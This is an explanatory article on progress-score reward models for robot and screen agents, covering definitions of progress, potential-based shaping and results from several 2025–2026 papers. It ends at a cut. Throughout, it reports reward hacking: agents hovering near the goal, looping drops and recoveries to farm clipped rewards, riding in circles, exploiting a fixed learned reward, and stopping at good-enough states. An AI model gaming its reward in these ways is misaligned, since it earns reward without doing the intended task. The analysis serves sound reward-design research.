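# Definitions of task progress in learned reward models for agents

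## Reward, value and five meanings of progress

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring what it does and adjusting it to do more of what scored well. Engineers use it to train robots and software agents that operate a computer or phone by reading the screen and clicking. Scoring is the hard part because, although people can usually tell whether a robot has finished a job, a robot scored only at the finish learns slowly. Researchers have therefore built models called progress estimators, which take a recording of the attempt so far and output a number for how far the task has come. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models for robots, lists early examples from 2017 onwards. The number can stand for several different quantities, and the choice of quantity may affect how a robot trained on it learns to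 behave.

### Policies, rewards and values

Two example tasks help explain the basic terms. In the first, a robot arm has to put a mug away by opening the cupboard, picking up the mug, setting it on the shelf and closing the door. In the second, a web browser agent has to change the delivery address on a shopping account by opening the account page, finding the address form, typing the new address and saving it.

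A policy is the rule that picks the next action from what the agent observes. The arm observes camera images and its own joint angles, and its actions are small movements. The browser agent observes a screenshot, and its actions are clicks and keystrokes. Both policies are usually large neural networks. A rollout is one attempt by the policy, from the start until success, failure or a time limit. A demonstration is a recording of somebody else doing the task, typically a person steering the arm by remote control. Most demonstrations in the large robot datasets are successes.

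A reward is a number that the agent receives after each step, and the return is the total over the whole rollout. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the highest average over many rollouts, since the same policy can put the mug on the shelf in one attempt and drop it in the next. Usually the total is a weighted one. With a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the return is

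r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the next step, r₁ for the step after it, and so on. At γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 0.37. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the ordinary reason for discounting, which is that a longer delay means more uncertainty about what will happen. Discounting also puts a price on time. The same success is worth less 20 steps away than 10 steps away, whether or not anyone is in a hurry.

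The value function, usually written V^π(s), gives the expected discounted return from state s if the agent follows policy π from then on. A state is the agent's situation at a given moment. The same state can have different values under different policies. For example, a state with a mug half over the edge of the shelf has a fairly high value under a deft policy and a low one under a clumsy policy, though the picture is identical.

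### Why a signal at the end teaches slowly

The simplest reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Suppose an untrained arm gets through each of the four stages of the mug task one time in ten. It then completes the whole task once in 10,000 attempts, which at a minute per attempt is about a week of continuous work for a single reward. Until then, the training algorithm cannot distinguish better attempts from worse ones, because an attempt that drops the mug at the shelf earns 0, the same as one in which the arm never moves.

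Even the rare successful rollout gives limited information about which actions helped. Many training algorithms, known as policy-gradient methods, make each action in a rollout more or less likely depending on how much better or worse than expected the outcome was. If the only reward is one number for the whole rollout, a useful grasp and an unnecessary ten-second detour are reinforced equally, and the difference between them emerges only over many rollouts. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), which addresses the problem of assigning credit to individual steps, describes a late reward as a weak, high-variance signal for early decisions.

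Screen agents have the same trouble. *ClawGUI* (2026), a framework for training them, starts from a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of the task and notes that slow-loading interfaces make matters worse, because the consequence of a click may show up only later. The remedy there is a second model that compares the screenshots before and after each action, reads the list of earlier actions, and scores the step; the training reward is the sum of the two. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), writes the ideal reward in the same two parts:

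R = 1[task completed at this step] + λ · φ(state, action, goal)

The first term is the success signal, φ scores every step, and λ sets the weight of φ. Designing φ is difficult because too little signal hinders learning and too much can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy collects reward without completing the task.

### Five labels for one estimator

A progress estimator is one way to supply φ. It takes the task and the agent's observations so far and outputs a progress score, usually between 0 at the start and 1 when the task is done. *Event2Reward* (2026), a typical design, takes the instruction in words, an image of the starting scene, a short run of recent frames and, optionally, a picture of the finished task. A vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text, assigns probabilities to a set of progress values, and the score is their probability-weighted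 average.

The training targets, not the architecture, determine what a score of 0.6 means. Every frame in the training data has a progress label, the number the estimator should reproduce, and designers have used five main kinds of label. In the formulas, E is the average over possible futures under a policy π.

| Label | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed fraction | t / T | Frame t of a demonstration that lasted T steps counts as t/T done, whatever is happening in it. |
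| Temporal distance | d(s) = E[steps from s to the goal], or as a score 1 − d(s)/D | The label is the number of steps still needed under π, and dividing by a maximum D puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. |
| Discounted value | V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] | The label is the reward still to come under π, with each later step counting for less. |
| Success probability | P(s) = Pr(π eventually completes the task from s) | The label is the chance of finishing at all, at whatever speed. |
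| Subtask fraction | k / K, or the summed weights of the k finished stages | The label is the share of the K listed stages that the agent has completed. |

These five measures can give very different values for the same moment, each correct under its own definition. Suppose the cupboard is open and the arm has just picked up the mug, so two of the four stages are complete and the subtask fraction is 0.5. In the demonstration, this moment came 24 seconds into a 40-second recording, so the elapsed fraction is 0.6. The current policy is slower than the demonstrator and needs another 30 one-second steps. With D set to 40, this temporal distance gives a score of 0.25. The policy gets the mug onto the shelf and shuts the door nine times in ten, so the success probability is 0.9. With γ at 0.99 and a reward of 1 for success, the discounted value is 0.9 × 0.99²⁹, or about 0.67.

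Two of the labels, elapsed fraction and subtask fraction, describe what has already happened and can be defined without a policy. Temporal distance, discounted value and success probability are forecasts that depend on which policy acts from the current state onward. The average number of steps to the goal is infinite if that policy sometimes never reaches it, so a definition of temporal distance must also either count only successful attempts or cap the number of steps.

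When the only reward is 1 for success, discounted value is closely related to success probability and temporal distance. If γ is 1, it equals the success probability. If γ is below 1 and the policy always succeeds in a fixed number of steps from each state, it ranks states by temporal distance, with closer states higher. In other cases with γ below 1, it combines the chance of success with the time needed, and a lower γ gives more weight to speed.

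Published work uses "progress" for most of these meanings. Zhang and colleagues complain that methods with similar names often solve different problems. One predicts a success probability from an image, for example, and another predicts a percentage from a video. They add that a score given without explanation may be progress, success likelihood, value, similarity to the goal or distance from it. Recent papers support this. The "progress score" in *Retrieve to Act* (2026) measures temporal distance to completion on a scale from 0 to 1. *PF-RL* (2026) uses "progress value" for a goal-conditioned value function, which takes the goal as an input. *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for what its title calls value models, uses the elapsed fraction as a proxy for progress in one of its tests.

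*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same confusion over the word "reward". It sorts 114 methods by what their raw output indicates: whether the task is done, how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, how much time or return remains, or some mixture of these. These groups don't match the five labels in the table (time left and expected return, for instance, share a group), but the paper separates the meanings within each group by what would affect them. A change of speed alters the time left, a change of policy alters the expected return, and a mistake about which stage the robot has reached makes any measure of progress within that stage unreliable.

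### Three uses of a score

What a score means is separate from how people use it. Scores have three main uses, and an estimator that works well for one can be useless for another.

The first use is as a reward in reinforcement learning. The score, or more often its change from one step to the next, goes directly into the return, which the policy learns to increase. One way of adding it, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged under certain conditions. Reward is the most demanding use, because if the estimator credits anything besides progress, training will tend to find it. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment called CriticHack in which training a policy against a fixed learned reward could raise both the success rate and the number of failures involving the wrong object.

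A score can also be used to weight training data. The policy learns by imitating recorded actions, and the engineer discards or down-weights the stretches in which the score stood still or fell. Because the recordings are fixed, the policy can't explore to find behaviour that fools the estimator. Bias in the score still affects what the policy copies. If careful stretches of work score low, the policy will learn less from them.

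The third use is as a monitor. While the policy runs, a low or falling score triggers a stop, a retry or a call for help. Liang and colleagues describe one such system, Reward-DAgger, which uses a frozen progress estimator to decide when to ask a person to step in. A monitor has to detect trouble while there is still time to act, but it doesn't need to be able to rank finished attempts.

Liang and colleagues measured how much an evaluator's performance differs across these abilities. They ran 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, with labels for what had physically been achieved at each moment. RoboReward, which grades an attempt from 1 to 5, was among the best at picking out good attempts. The tenth of attempts it graded highest contained about twice the share of complete successes expected in a random tenth. In a second-by-second comparison on the same videos, however, it detected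 only 4.4% of the moments when the task went backwards. It would therefore be useful for choosing data, but as a step-by-step reward it would rarely fall when the robot undid its own work. A paper reporting that a model improves data selection thus gives little evidence that the model would work as a reward.

### Two routes to the shelf

Suppose the cupboard is open, the arm is holding the mug, and there are two ways to finish. On route A, the arm holds the mug by the rim and goes straight to the shelf, which takes 10 steps and succeeds 90% of the time. On route B, the arm sets the mug down, takes a firmer grip around the body and then goes to the shelf, which takes 20 steps and succeeds 99% of the time. On both routes, failures happen at the last step, when the gripper opens and the mug either stands or falls. Until then, failing attempts look the same as successful ones. The browser agent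 has a similar choice between letting autofill complete the address form and pressing save, or checking every field first.

Which route should earn the higher reward depends on what the user wants. Suppose an arm repeats the task all day and resetting between attempts takes no time. In 1,000 steps, route A allows 100 attempts and leaves 90 mugs on the shelf and 10 on the floor. Route B allows 50 attempts and leaves, on average, 49.5 mugs on the shelf and 0.5 on the floor. If the mugs are steel, route A nearly doubles the output. Route B is better if one fall outweighs more than about 4.3 successful placements (route A's 40.5 extra placements divided by its 9.5 extra falls). A household with one porcelain mug to put away and no other task waiting has very little reason to choose route A. A reward is sound if policies that do the task better by the intended standard also score higher, so somebody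 has to set that standard before anyone can check the reward against it.

Progress scores may reward speed even when the user never asked for it. Discounting lowers the value of a future reward with every extra step needed to reach it. Temporal distance counts steps, so, as Liang and colleagues point out, a slow but correct attempt has more steps left than a fast one in the same task state. Zhang and colleagues add that an estimator has to distinguish slow but useful work from behaviour that achieves nothing, which is hard when careful alignment and idling both look like a long plateau.

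The other suspicion is that a score rewards resemblance to the demonstrators. Estimators learn mostly from successful demonstrations, so they learn how those particular people succeeded. If every demonstrator took route A, no recording shows anyone putting the mug down again, and an estimator might well treat the first move of route B as a step backwards. *StainFlow* (2026) raises this worry about screen agents, where estimators that follow task stages may tie a task with many solutions to one chain of subtasks. Resemblance can also hide a failure. Liang and colleagues describe a robot that is supposed to wipe away a stain but sweeps a rag across the table and leaves the stain there. A score based on motion, elapsed time or resemblance to successful videos still rises.

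There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Liang and colleagues tested evaluators on videos where the task went backwards or ended unfinished. For nearly two thirds of the evaluators, scores more often than not followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. This does not show that they reward speed, since a score that rises with elapsed time would also rise during a stall. It fits the suspicion about likeness better, because later frames in a normal successful demonstration are nearly always closer to completion.

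## How a progress score becomes a reward

An estimator gives a score for each moment of an attempt, while a learning algorithm needs a reward for each step. The designer must choose a formula to convert scores into rewards. Several natural choices reward the agent for stalling or undoing its own work, even if every score is accurate. In the formulas below, Φ(s) is the progress score of state s.

### Paying the score itself

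The most direct formula makes the reward at each step equal to the progress score of the state just reached. Even when the scores are accurate, this rewards an agent for time spent near the goal. For example, a robot arm that puts a mug away in 10 even steps receives a total reward of 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0 = 5.5, and the episode ends. An arm that holds the mug just short of the shelf, at a score of 0.9, receives 90 over 100 steps.

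A bonus for success doesn't easily fix this. Without discounting, no bonus is big enough, because the arm can hover until just before the time limit and then finish, collecting both the hovering reward and the bonus. With γ at 0.99, each step of delay earns 0.9 and reduces the final reward by 1%, so hovering remains worthwhile until the bonus exceeds 89. The designer could instead let the episode continue after success, so that a mug on the shelf earns 1 per step, more than the 0.9 from hovering. That works if the last move is safe, but if a fall would leave the score at 0 permanently, hovering still earns more whenever the last move has less than a 90% chance of success.

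### Paying the change in the score

The progress difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the state after the step, removes the pay for hovering. ProgRM, a progress estimator for screen agents, supplies rewards of this kind. An agent that stays put earns nothing, and a setback costs exactly what the lost ground had earned. Over a whole episode of T steps without discounting, the intermediate scores cancel in pairs, which mathematicians call telescoping:

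(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_{T−1}) = Φ_T − Φ₀

The total reward depends only on the first and last scores. A quick attempt and a slow one that start and end at the same scores get the same total, and so does an attempt in which the agent sets the mug down halfway and picks it up again, as on route B.

Without a separate success signal, the agent's total reward is the score the estimator gives its final state. If the estimator gives 0.95 to a wiped table that still has its stain and 1 to a clean table, the robot has very little reason to learn to remove the stain. If some odd pose scores higher than a finished task, training can also lead the robot to it.

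Estimators are noisy, and their scores sometimes fall when nothing has gone wrong. Clipping negative differences to zero avoids penalizing the agent for these errors, but then losses no longer cancel gains. Suppose the arm puts the mug down and picks it up again, so the score goes from 0.5 to 0.3 and back to 0.5. The arm loses nothing on the way down and earns 0.2 on the way up. It can repeat this forever, and five cycles earn as much as the entire task. Even if the arm is motionless and noise makes its score flicker between 0.50 and 0.52, it earns 0.02 every second step, which adds up to 1 over 100 steps.

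In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing its best policy. Their answer is to keep the true reward and add

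F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to it, where γ is the learner's own discount factor and Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state. The only difference from the plain progress difference is the γ in front of the new score.

The proof is short. Add up F over T steps, discounting as the learner does:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = γ^T Φ_T − Φ₀

If the episode never ends and the scores have an upper limit, γ^T Φ_T shrinks to zero and only −Φ₀ remains. The agent cannot influence Φ₀, the score of its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for training robot arms on learned progress scores, makes the same argument for individual actions. In state s, shaping lowers the long-run value of every action by Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

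Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any change to the true reward other than rescaling it or adding a difference of potentials may produce a worse policy on some task, unless the designer knows more about that task.

Real episodes end, so γ^T Φ_T doesn't vanish. Suppose the browser agent has filled in the address form and its state scores 0.9. It can quit, or it can press save, which works 40% of the time and otherwise clears the form and ends the episode at a score of 0. Only a saved address earns the true reward of 1, so pressing save is better. But if γ is 0.99 and the final state keeps its score, the shaped reward is −0.009 for quitting and −0.104 on average for pressing save, so the agent learns to quit.

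Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the missing condition that the potential of every terminal state must be zero. In the example, quitting then earns −0.9 and pressing save earns −0.5, so the agent presses save. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the condition also applies when a time limit cuts an episode off. In effect, the agent collects the shaping reward as the score rises and loses it at the end, whether it has succeeded, failed or run out of time. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, loosen the condition so that the expected remainder may take any value, as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's next action.

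When the progress score is subtracted at the end of an attempt, the agent's reward for the last step of a successful attempt is the success reward minus the score it had just before. If that score were higher than the success reward, the agent would receive a negative reward for succeeding, so the designer has to keep the highest score below the success reward.

A learned estimator may also change during training, as engineers retrain it on new attempts. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this doesn't change the best policy either. Müller and Kudenko (2026) rely on this result in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. The cancellation works as long as the score added when the agent enters a state equals the score subtracted when it leaves. If a state scores 0.6 when the agent enters and a retrained estimator scores it 0.5 when the agent leaves,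 the agent keeps 0.1 of reward that should have cancelled. Müller and Kudenko avoid this mismatch by recomputing all their stored rewards after each retraining.

### What a plain difference adds

Many learners discount, and a designer who pays them plain differences leaves out the γ. The consequence follows from one line of algebra:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracket is the shaping term, which cannot change the best policy if the theorem's conditions hold. The remaining term adds (1 − γ) times the new score to the reward at every step. A plain difference under discounting therefore still gives the agent a small reward for spending time in high-scoring states, as the first formula did. At γ = 0.99, an arm that stays at a score of 0.9 gets 0.009 a step on top of the shaping term, which adds up to a discounted total of 0.9 over an endless episode.

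Tan and colleagues derive the same remainder by summing over the whole episode. They conclude that the agent will reach a good-enough state and stay there, which is slightly too strong. If the finished state scores 1 and the last step is certain to work, finishing still earns more than stopping at 0.9. The remainder becomes a problem when the last step is risky. Suppose the arm holds the mug at the edge of the shelf, at a score of 0.9. It can hover there indefinitely or try the last move, which succeeds with probability p. Success earns the true reward of 1 and ends the episode. If the move fails, the mug breaks and the score stays at 0 forever. The table gives the discounted return of each choice with γ at 0.99.

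| Reward | Return from trying | Return from not trying | The arm tries if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | p | 0 | p is above 0 |
| Success reward plus the score itself | 2p | 90 | never |
| Success reward plus clipped differences | 1.1p | about 10, by dropping to 0.7 and recovering | never |
| Plain differences only | p − 0.9 | 0 | p is above 0.9 |
| Success reward plus plain differences | 2p − 0.9 | 0 | p is above 0.45 |
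| Success reward plus shaping term | p − 0.9 | −0.9 | p is above 0 |

With the shaping term, trying the last move earns exactly p more than hovering, where p is the chance of success, just as it does under the true reward. With plain differences, hovering earns more than trying whenever p is below 45%. This matters most early in training, when the policy nearly always fails at the last move. The arm then learns to stop trying, so it never gets the practice that would raise p. A larger success reward lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it. At a success reward of 10, the threshold is about 8%.

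### The ideal potential

Any potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but some help the agent find it much sooner. The best choice in theory is V*, the value function of the best possible policy. The value of a state equals the reward for the best next action plus γ times the value of the next state, averaged over possible outcomes. If Φ = V*, the shaped reward r + γV*(s′) − V*(s) therefore averages zero for a best action and less than zero for any other. Suppose the mug is 10 steps from the shelf on a route that never fails, so V* is 0.99⁹, or about 0.914. A step along that route earns a shaped reward of zero, while a wasted step that leaves the mug where it was earns about −0.009, so the agent can tell which step was better before the episode ends.

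Even V* works well as a potential only if the agent's initial value estimates suit it. In a 2025 paper, Müller and Kudenko used V* as the potential for an agent that had to cross a 25-by-25 grid while estimating the value of each action in each square. When these estimates started at 1 or −1, the agent had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned fast but its performance took longer to stabilize, and an offset of 0.01 fixed that. The starting values matter because the agent compares each shaped reward with its current estimate. If the estimates are too high, it keeps trying other actions after finding the right one, and if they are too low, it sticks with the first poor action it tries.

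A learned score differs from V* in ways that can slow the agent down. The shaping term is positive only when the score rises by more than (1 − γ)/γ times its current value. With γ = 0.99, in a 1,000-step task where the score rises by 0.001 a step, every step after the first tenth of the task earns a negative shaping reward, even though every step is useful. A subtask fraction has a similar weakness because it stays constant within a stage, so each step earns a small negative reward until the stage is complete. Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, which shifts each intermediate reward by a fixed amount and corrects the starting mismatch. The final step absorbs the whole shift, so the method is less suited to tasks with short episodes or important end states.

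### What the definition of progress can change

If the designer keeps the true success reward and meets the theorem's conditions, all five definitions of progress lead to the same best policy. They differ only in how fast the agent finds it. An elapsed-fraction score that drops on an unfamiliar route will discourage that route early in training, but it can't lower the route's final ranking.

The definition of progress affects what the agent learns once the designer drops the success reward, clips the differences between successive scores, rewards a discounting learner with undiscounted differences, or lets the agent keep its last score when the episode ends. The score then becomes part of the goal, so a robot trained on elapsed fraction and a robot trained on success probability will pursue different goals.

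The guarantee covers the true reward as the designer wrote it, including any preference for speed. With a success reward discounted at 0.99, the quick route A scores slightly higher than the careful route B (0.822 against 0.818). Shaping with a success probability, which is higher on route B, would not change that order. A user who wants route B has to change the success reward or the discount.

### A preserved optimum that agents fail to reach

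The theorem is about which policy is best and doesn't guarantee that an agent will find it in the time available. *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023) shows how far an agent can fall short of the best policy in practice. It studies language reward shaping, in which a model compares the agent's behaviour with a written instruction and gives a reward when they match. The experiments used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are very rare. Huang and colleagues trained the agent with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and random network distillation (RND), which adds a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar screens.

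The reward model had a language encoder, a visual encoder and a classifier trained on 5,000 annotated clips from the game. Because a poor result might have come from a poor model, the experiments also included three simulated reward models without errors. One rewarded only behaviour that matched an instruction completely and in the right order. Another also gave half the reward for partial matches. The last rewarded matches in any order.

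| Agent | Area under the learning curve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with curiosity bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| … plus trained language reward | 0.069 | 16.7% |
| … plus simulated reward, full matches in order | 0.608 | 100% |
| … plus simulated reward, partial matches allowed | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| … plus simulated reward, any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Partial credit caused most of the harm. When the reward ignored the order of the instructions, the agent kept trying to collect the reward for the last one, to walk left to the door, without first fetching the key that opens it. Yet the simulated rewards were designed so that partial matches always gave less total reward than success, so in principle reaching the goal was still the best policy. Even the perfect reward's improvement over the curiosity bonus was not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the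 instructions described only one way through the room, while the agent without them found a shortcut by jumping off a cliff.

The study covers one game, and the trained language reward did speed up learning in its easiest room. The study also predates the current generation of vision-language models, but the partial-credit problem doesn't depend on weak models, since the simulated rewards made no recognition errors.

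Converting a reward so that it provably preserves the best policy can slow the agent's learning. Forbes and colleagues tested three methods of converting a curiosity bonus this way, again on Montezuma's Revenge, and none beat the unconverted bonus. One method subtracts the episode's entire bonus at the last step, and another lowers the bonus to zero as training goes on. Their own method, which adjusts the bonus only when it would change which action the agent prefers, did beat the unconverted bonus. These bonuses rewarded novelty rather than progress, but the lesson also applies to progress rewards. A designer with a limited number of training attempts may do better with a reward that lacks the guarantee.

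### Bad labels as reward and as potential

If the theorem holds up in practice, a poor progress score should do much less harm as a potential than as a reward. The 2026 paper by Müller and Kudenko comes close to testing this directly. In their system, a small vision-language model compares pairs of images from the agent's own attempts and picks the one closer to the goal. The system then trains a network on these choices to give preferred images higher scores. A squashing function keeps the scores between 0 and 0.9, below the success reward of 1, and terminal states get 0. The system uses these scores as the potential, on top of the task's own success reward.

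The experiments compared this approach with an agent trained on only the success reward, an agent trained on a hand-written reward, and RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that trains the same kind of network but uses its output directly as the reward. RL-VLM-F also received the success reward to make the comparison fair. The experiments covered seven simulated tasks, such as opening a window or a microwave, with five training runs for each.

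The vision-language models gave fairly poor labels. Always choosing the same side would have been right 49.5% of the time. The models were right 60% to 75% of the time on the three kitchen tasks, 59% on pressing a button, 55% on opening a window, and slightly less often than that baseline on opening a drawer and a door. One of the two models favoured the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, regardless of which image came second.

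Using these labels as a potential sped up learning over the success reward alone in all five tasks where the labels were better than chance. On the drawer and door tasks they helped only slightly, but the agent never did worse than one trained without them. RL-VLM-F did about as well on the window and microwave tasks but interfered with learning on the button, burner and light switch tasks. On the button task, shaping with the labels overtook the handwritten reward, which was not potential-based and led to worse policies.

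Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with a simulated labeller of known accuracy on the door task, with 20 runs at each accuracy level. Learning became clearly more efficient from 60% accuracy upwards. When every label was wrong, the potential rewarded moving away from the goal. The agent then started out behind the one with no shaping but still learned the task, as the theorem predicts. It ended up ahead, which the theorem doesn't predict and which they tentatively attribute to extra exploration. These are short simulated tasks in which an agent can reach the goal by chance. In a task where it never does, a misleading potential might leave it with nothing to correct the mistake.

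### An estimator that also declares success

Müller and Kudenko took the success reward from the simulator. A real robot has no simulator to detect when the mug is on the shelf, so Tan and colleagues use the progress estimator instead. Their estimator is a vision-language model trained on about 3,400 hours of video from robots, simulations and people. Annotators mark the stages of each recording, the same number of frames is sampled from each stage, and each frame's label is its place in the resulting sequence. The label therefore depends on how many stages are complete and what fraction of the current stage's time has elapsed. In a four-stage mug task, a frame midway through the third stage gets 0.625, however long each stage took.

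The estimator outputs the relative change in progress between two images. A move from 0.5 to 0.6 counts as 0.2, because it covers a fifth of the remaining distance, and a drop from 0.5 to 0.4 counts as −0.2, because it loses a fifth of the distance already covered. The system turns these changes into a score by averaging three estimates: one accumulated from step to step, one measured from the starting image and one measured from the goal image. Before training on a new task, the system adapts the estimator using a single human demonstration.

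The reward has the form of the theorem, r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), except that the success reward r is 1 whenever the score reaches 0.95. The theorem still applies, but shaping now preserves the best policy for reaching a score of 0.95, even if that policy gets there through failed attempts that the estimator scores too high. In a separate test on 180 recorded attempts, the estimator classified 92.8% of the outcomes correctly, which is better than the general-purpose models in the comparison but still wrong about once in 14 attempts. Tan and colleagues warn that an exploring robot will reach scenes unlike the training data, where the estimator may give falsely high scores. They offer an optional check that keeps the score unchanged when the estimates from the starting image and the goal image disagree.

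Across 10 simulated tasks, shaping made little difference to final success (81.0%, against 79.9% with the success reward alone), but it cut the number of attempts needed to reach 80% of the final level from 560 to 395. This is the pattern one would expect if the theorem's conditions held. On eight real tasks the gap in success was much larger, at 95.2% against 68.0%, but that comparison used a different learning algorithm, so the reward may not account for all of it.

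Removing the policy-preserving form of the reward on three real tasks lowered average success from 85.0% to 41.3%. Tan and colleagues report that the robot learned to reach good-enough states and stopped there, as one would expect from the risky last move in the table above. Using any one of the three score estimates instead of their average lowered success by only 15.0 to 22.5 points, so how the system turned the score into a reward mattered more than how accurately it measured the score.

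### Giving up the guarantee on purpose

*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the theorem's reward but deliberately departs from it. It trains language-model agents in two text-based environments, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments). For each task, a pretrained model uses the task description and one successful example to write an ordered list of milestones, each with a numerical value. For washing a cup, finding it counts as 0.10, picking it up as 0.25 and carrying it to the sink as 0.40. Another pretrained model, which is not trained on the tasks, uses this list to score the agent's history. The score is in effect a weighted subtask fraction.

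Seven pretrained models identified which of two histories had progressed further with an average accuracy of 92.5%. Assigning a single history to the correct level of progress was harder. Accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 15 to 20% by chance.

The step reward is r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with γ at 0.99, but the learner adds up the rewards with a smaller discount, 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405, so the scores no longer cancel. By the same algebra as for plain differences, each step leaves an extra reward of (0.99 − 0.9405), or about 0.05, times the new score. That is about five times the leftover from plain differences at γ = 0.99. The agent also keeps part of its final score, since the terminal potential isn't zero. The smaller discount reduces the success reward too, so success 50 steps away counts for about 5% of its value, compared with about 60% at 0.99.

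Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is not policy-invariant shaping, and they intend this. Their reward is higher for an agent that makes progress early than for one that makes the same progress late, and higher for an agent that keeps its progress than for one that loses it and recovers. These preferences are reasonable in many household tasks, but they also penalise the arm on route B for setting the mug down to get a better grip, if holding the mug is a milestone.

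The experiments compare this reward with GRPO, which runs several attempts at the same task and gives every action in an attempt the same credit, based on how that attempt's outcome compares with the group's. The milestone reward raised success in all six comparisons, across three language models and the two environments with three runs each. The gains ranged from 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points and averaged 5.1. The model with the largest gain went from 66.4% to 74.7% on ScienceWorld.

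But the gain can't be attributed to the leftover reward from intermediate scores, because the milestone reward also gives each action its own credit, which plain GRPO doesn't, and that alone might explain the improvement. Zhao and colleagues used a factor of 0.95 throughout and didn't test others. With a factor of 1, the intermediate scores would cancel again, and with a zero terminal potential as well, the reward would meet the theorem's conditions. A run with those settings would show whether breaking the guarantee improved the agents' performance or just didn't visibly hurt it.

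## Elapsed fraction of a demonstration: ReWiND and Robometer

The elapsed fraction, t/T, takes the least work to produce of the five labels, because a program can compute it from the length of a video without anyone watching it. The label also works when every recording is a success, as is usual in robot data. Success-or-failure labels would then all be 1, and a network could reproduce them without using the images. The elapsed fraction changes from frame to frame, so each frame has its own target, and to predict it the network has to use something in the images that changes as the task goes on.

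### ReWiND

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) aim to teach a robot new tasks from a written instruction, without demonstrations of those tasks. Their progress estimator takes the instruction and 16 frames sampled from the video so far. Two pretrained networks, kept fixed during training, convert the frames and the instruction into lists of numbers. A small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, then scores each frame based only on the instruction, that frame and earlier ones.

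The training data consist of about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own setting, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open-X, a public collection of robot data. For an ordinary video, training reduces the squared difference between the score and t/T. For about one video in five, training substitutes a video of a different task and sets the target to 0 for every frame, so that the score depends on the instruction.

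ReWiND also rewinds most training videos. It picks a random frame, plays the video up to that point and then runs some frames backwards. If it stops at frame 24 of 40 and goes back 8 frames, the labels rise to 0.6 and then fall to 0.4. A reversed video of an arm grasping a cup looks like an arm dropping it, so the estimator gets examples of lost progress without anyone recording a failure. In a tenth of the rewound videos, only the last three frames run backwards, to imitate attempts that nearly succeed.

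A transformer normally receives a position marker with every frame, which lets it take a shortcut and predict progress by counting frames. Without any markers, it has trouble telling a push from a pull, because the two show similar images in opposite order. Zhang and colleagues therefore mark only the first frame. This makes counting harder, though probably not impossible, since a transformer can learn roughly how many frames it has received even without markers.

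They also tested the version with all the markers. On successful videos of unfamiliar tasks, the rank correlation between its scores and time rose from 0.79 to 0.85. But its ability to put attempts in the right order, from failed to nearly successful to successful, fell from 0.82 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. A high correlation with time is therefore weak evidence that an estimator is good, since a clock would correlate perfectly.

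ReWiND's reward at each step is the raw score, and a success adds a large bonus and ends the attempt. A person watches the robot and signals success. The bonus is 200 in simulation, where attempts last at most 128 steps, and 125 on the real robot, where they last at most 250. Rewarding the raw score at every step gives the robot a reason to hover near the goal, but these bonuses are large enough to prevent that if the robot can reliably complete the last move. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the value ReWiND uses to pretrain its simulated policy, delaying success by one step earns at most 1 and reduces the value of a 200 bonus by 2.

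In simulation, Zhang and colleagues trained the estimator and a starting policy on 20 tasks from Meta-World, a set of tasks for a robot arm, and then let the policy practise on 8 others for 100,000 steps, three times each. Average success (leaving out the top and bottom quarters of results) reached 79%, about twice that of VLC, the best competing learned reward. When the policy practised with the success bonus alone, its success rate stayed near zero. On a real robot with two arms, an hour of practice raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%, while with VLC it rose from 8% to 10%.

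The team that built the system reported these large gains. Practice did not help a policy that started out confidently doing the wrong task. The estimator also did badly at scoring a video of two arms successfully scrubbing a plate, probably because the sponge was partly hidden and the Open-X data contained no two-armed robots. In simulation, the demonstrations came from a scripted planner, which presumably works at much the same pace every time, so elapsed fraction is a cleaner label there than for demonstrations by people, who speed up, hesitate and fumble.

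### Robometer

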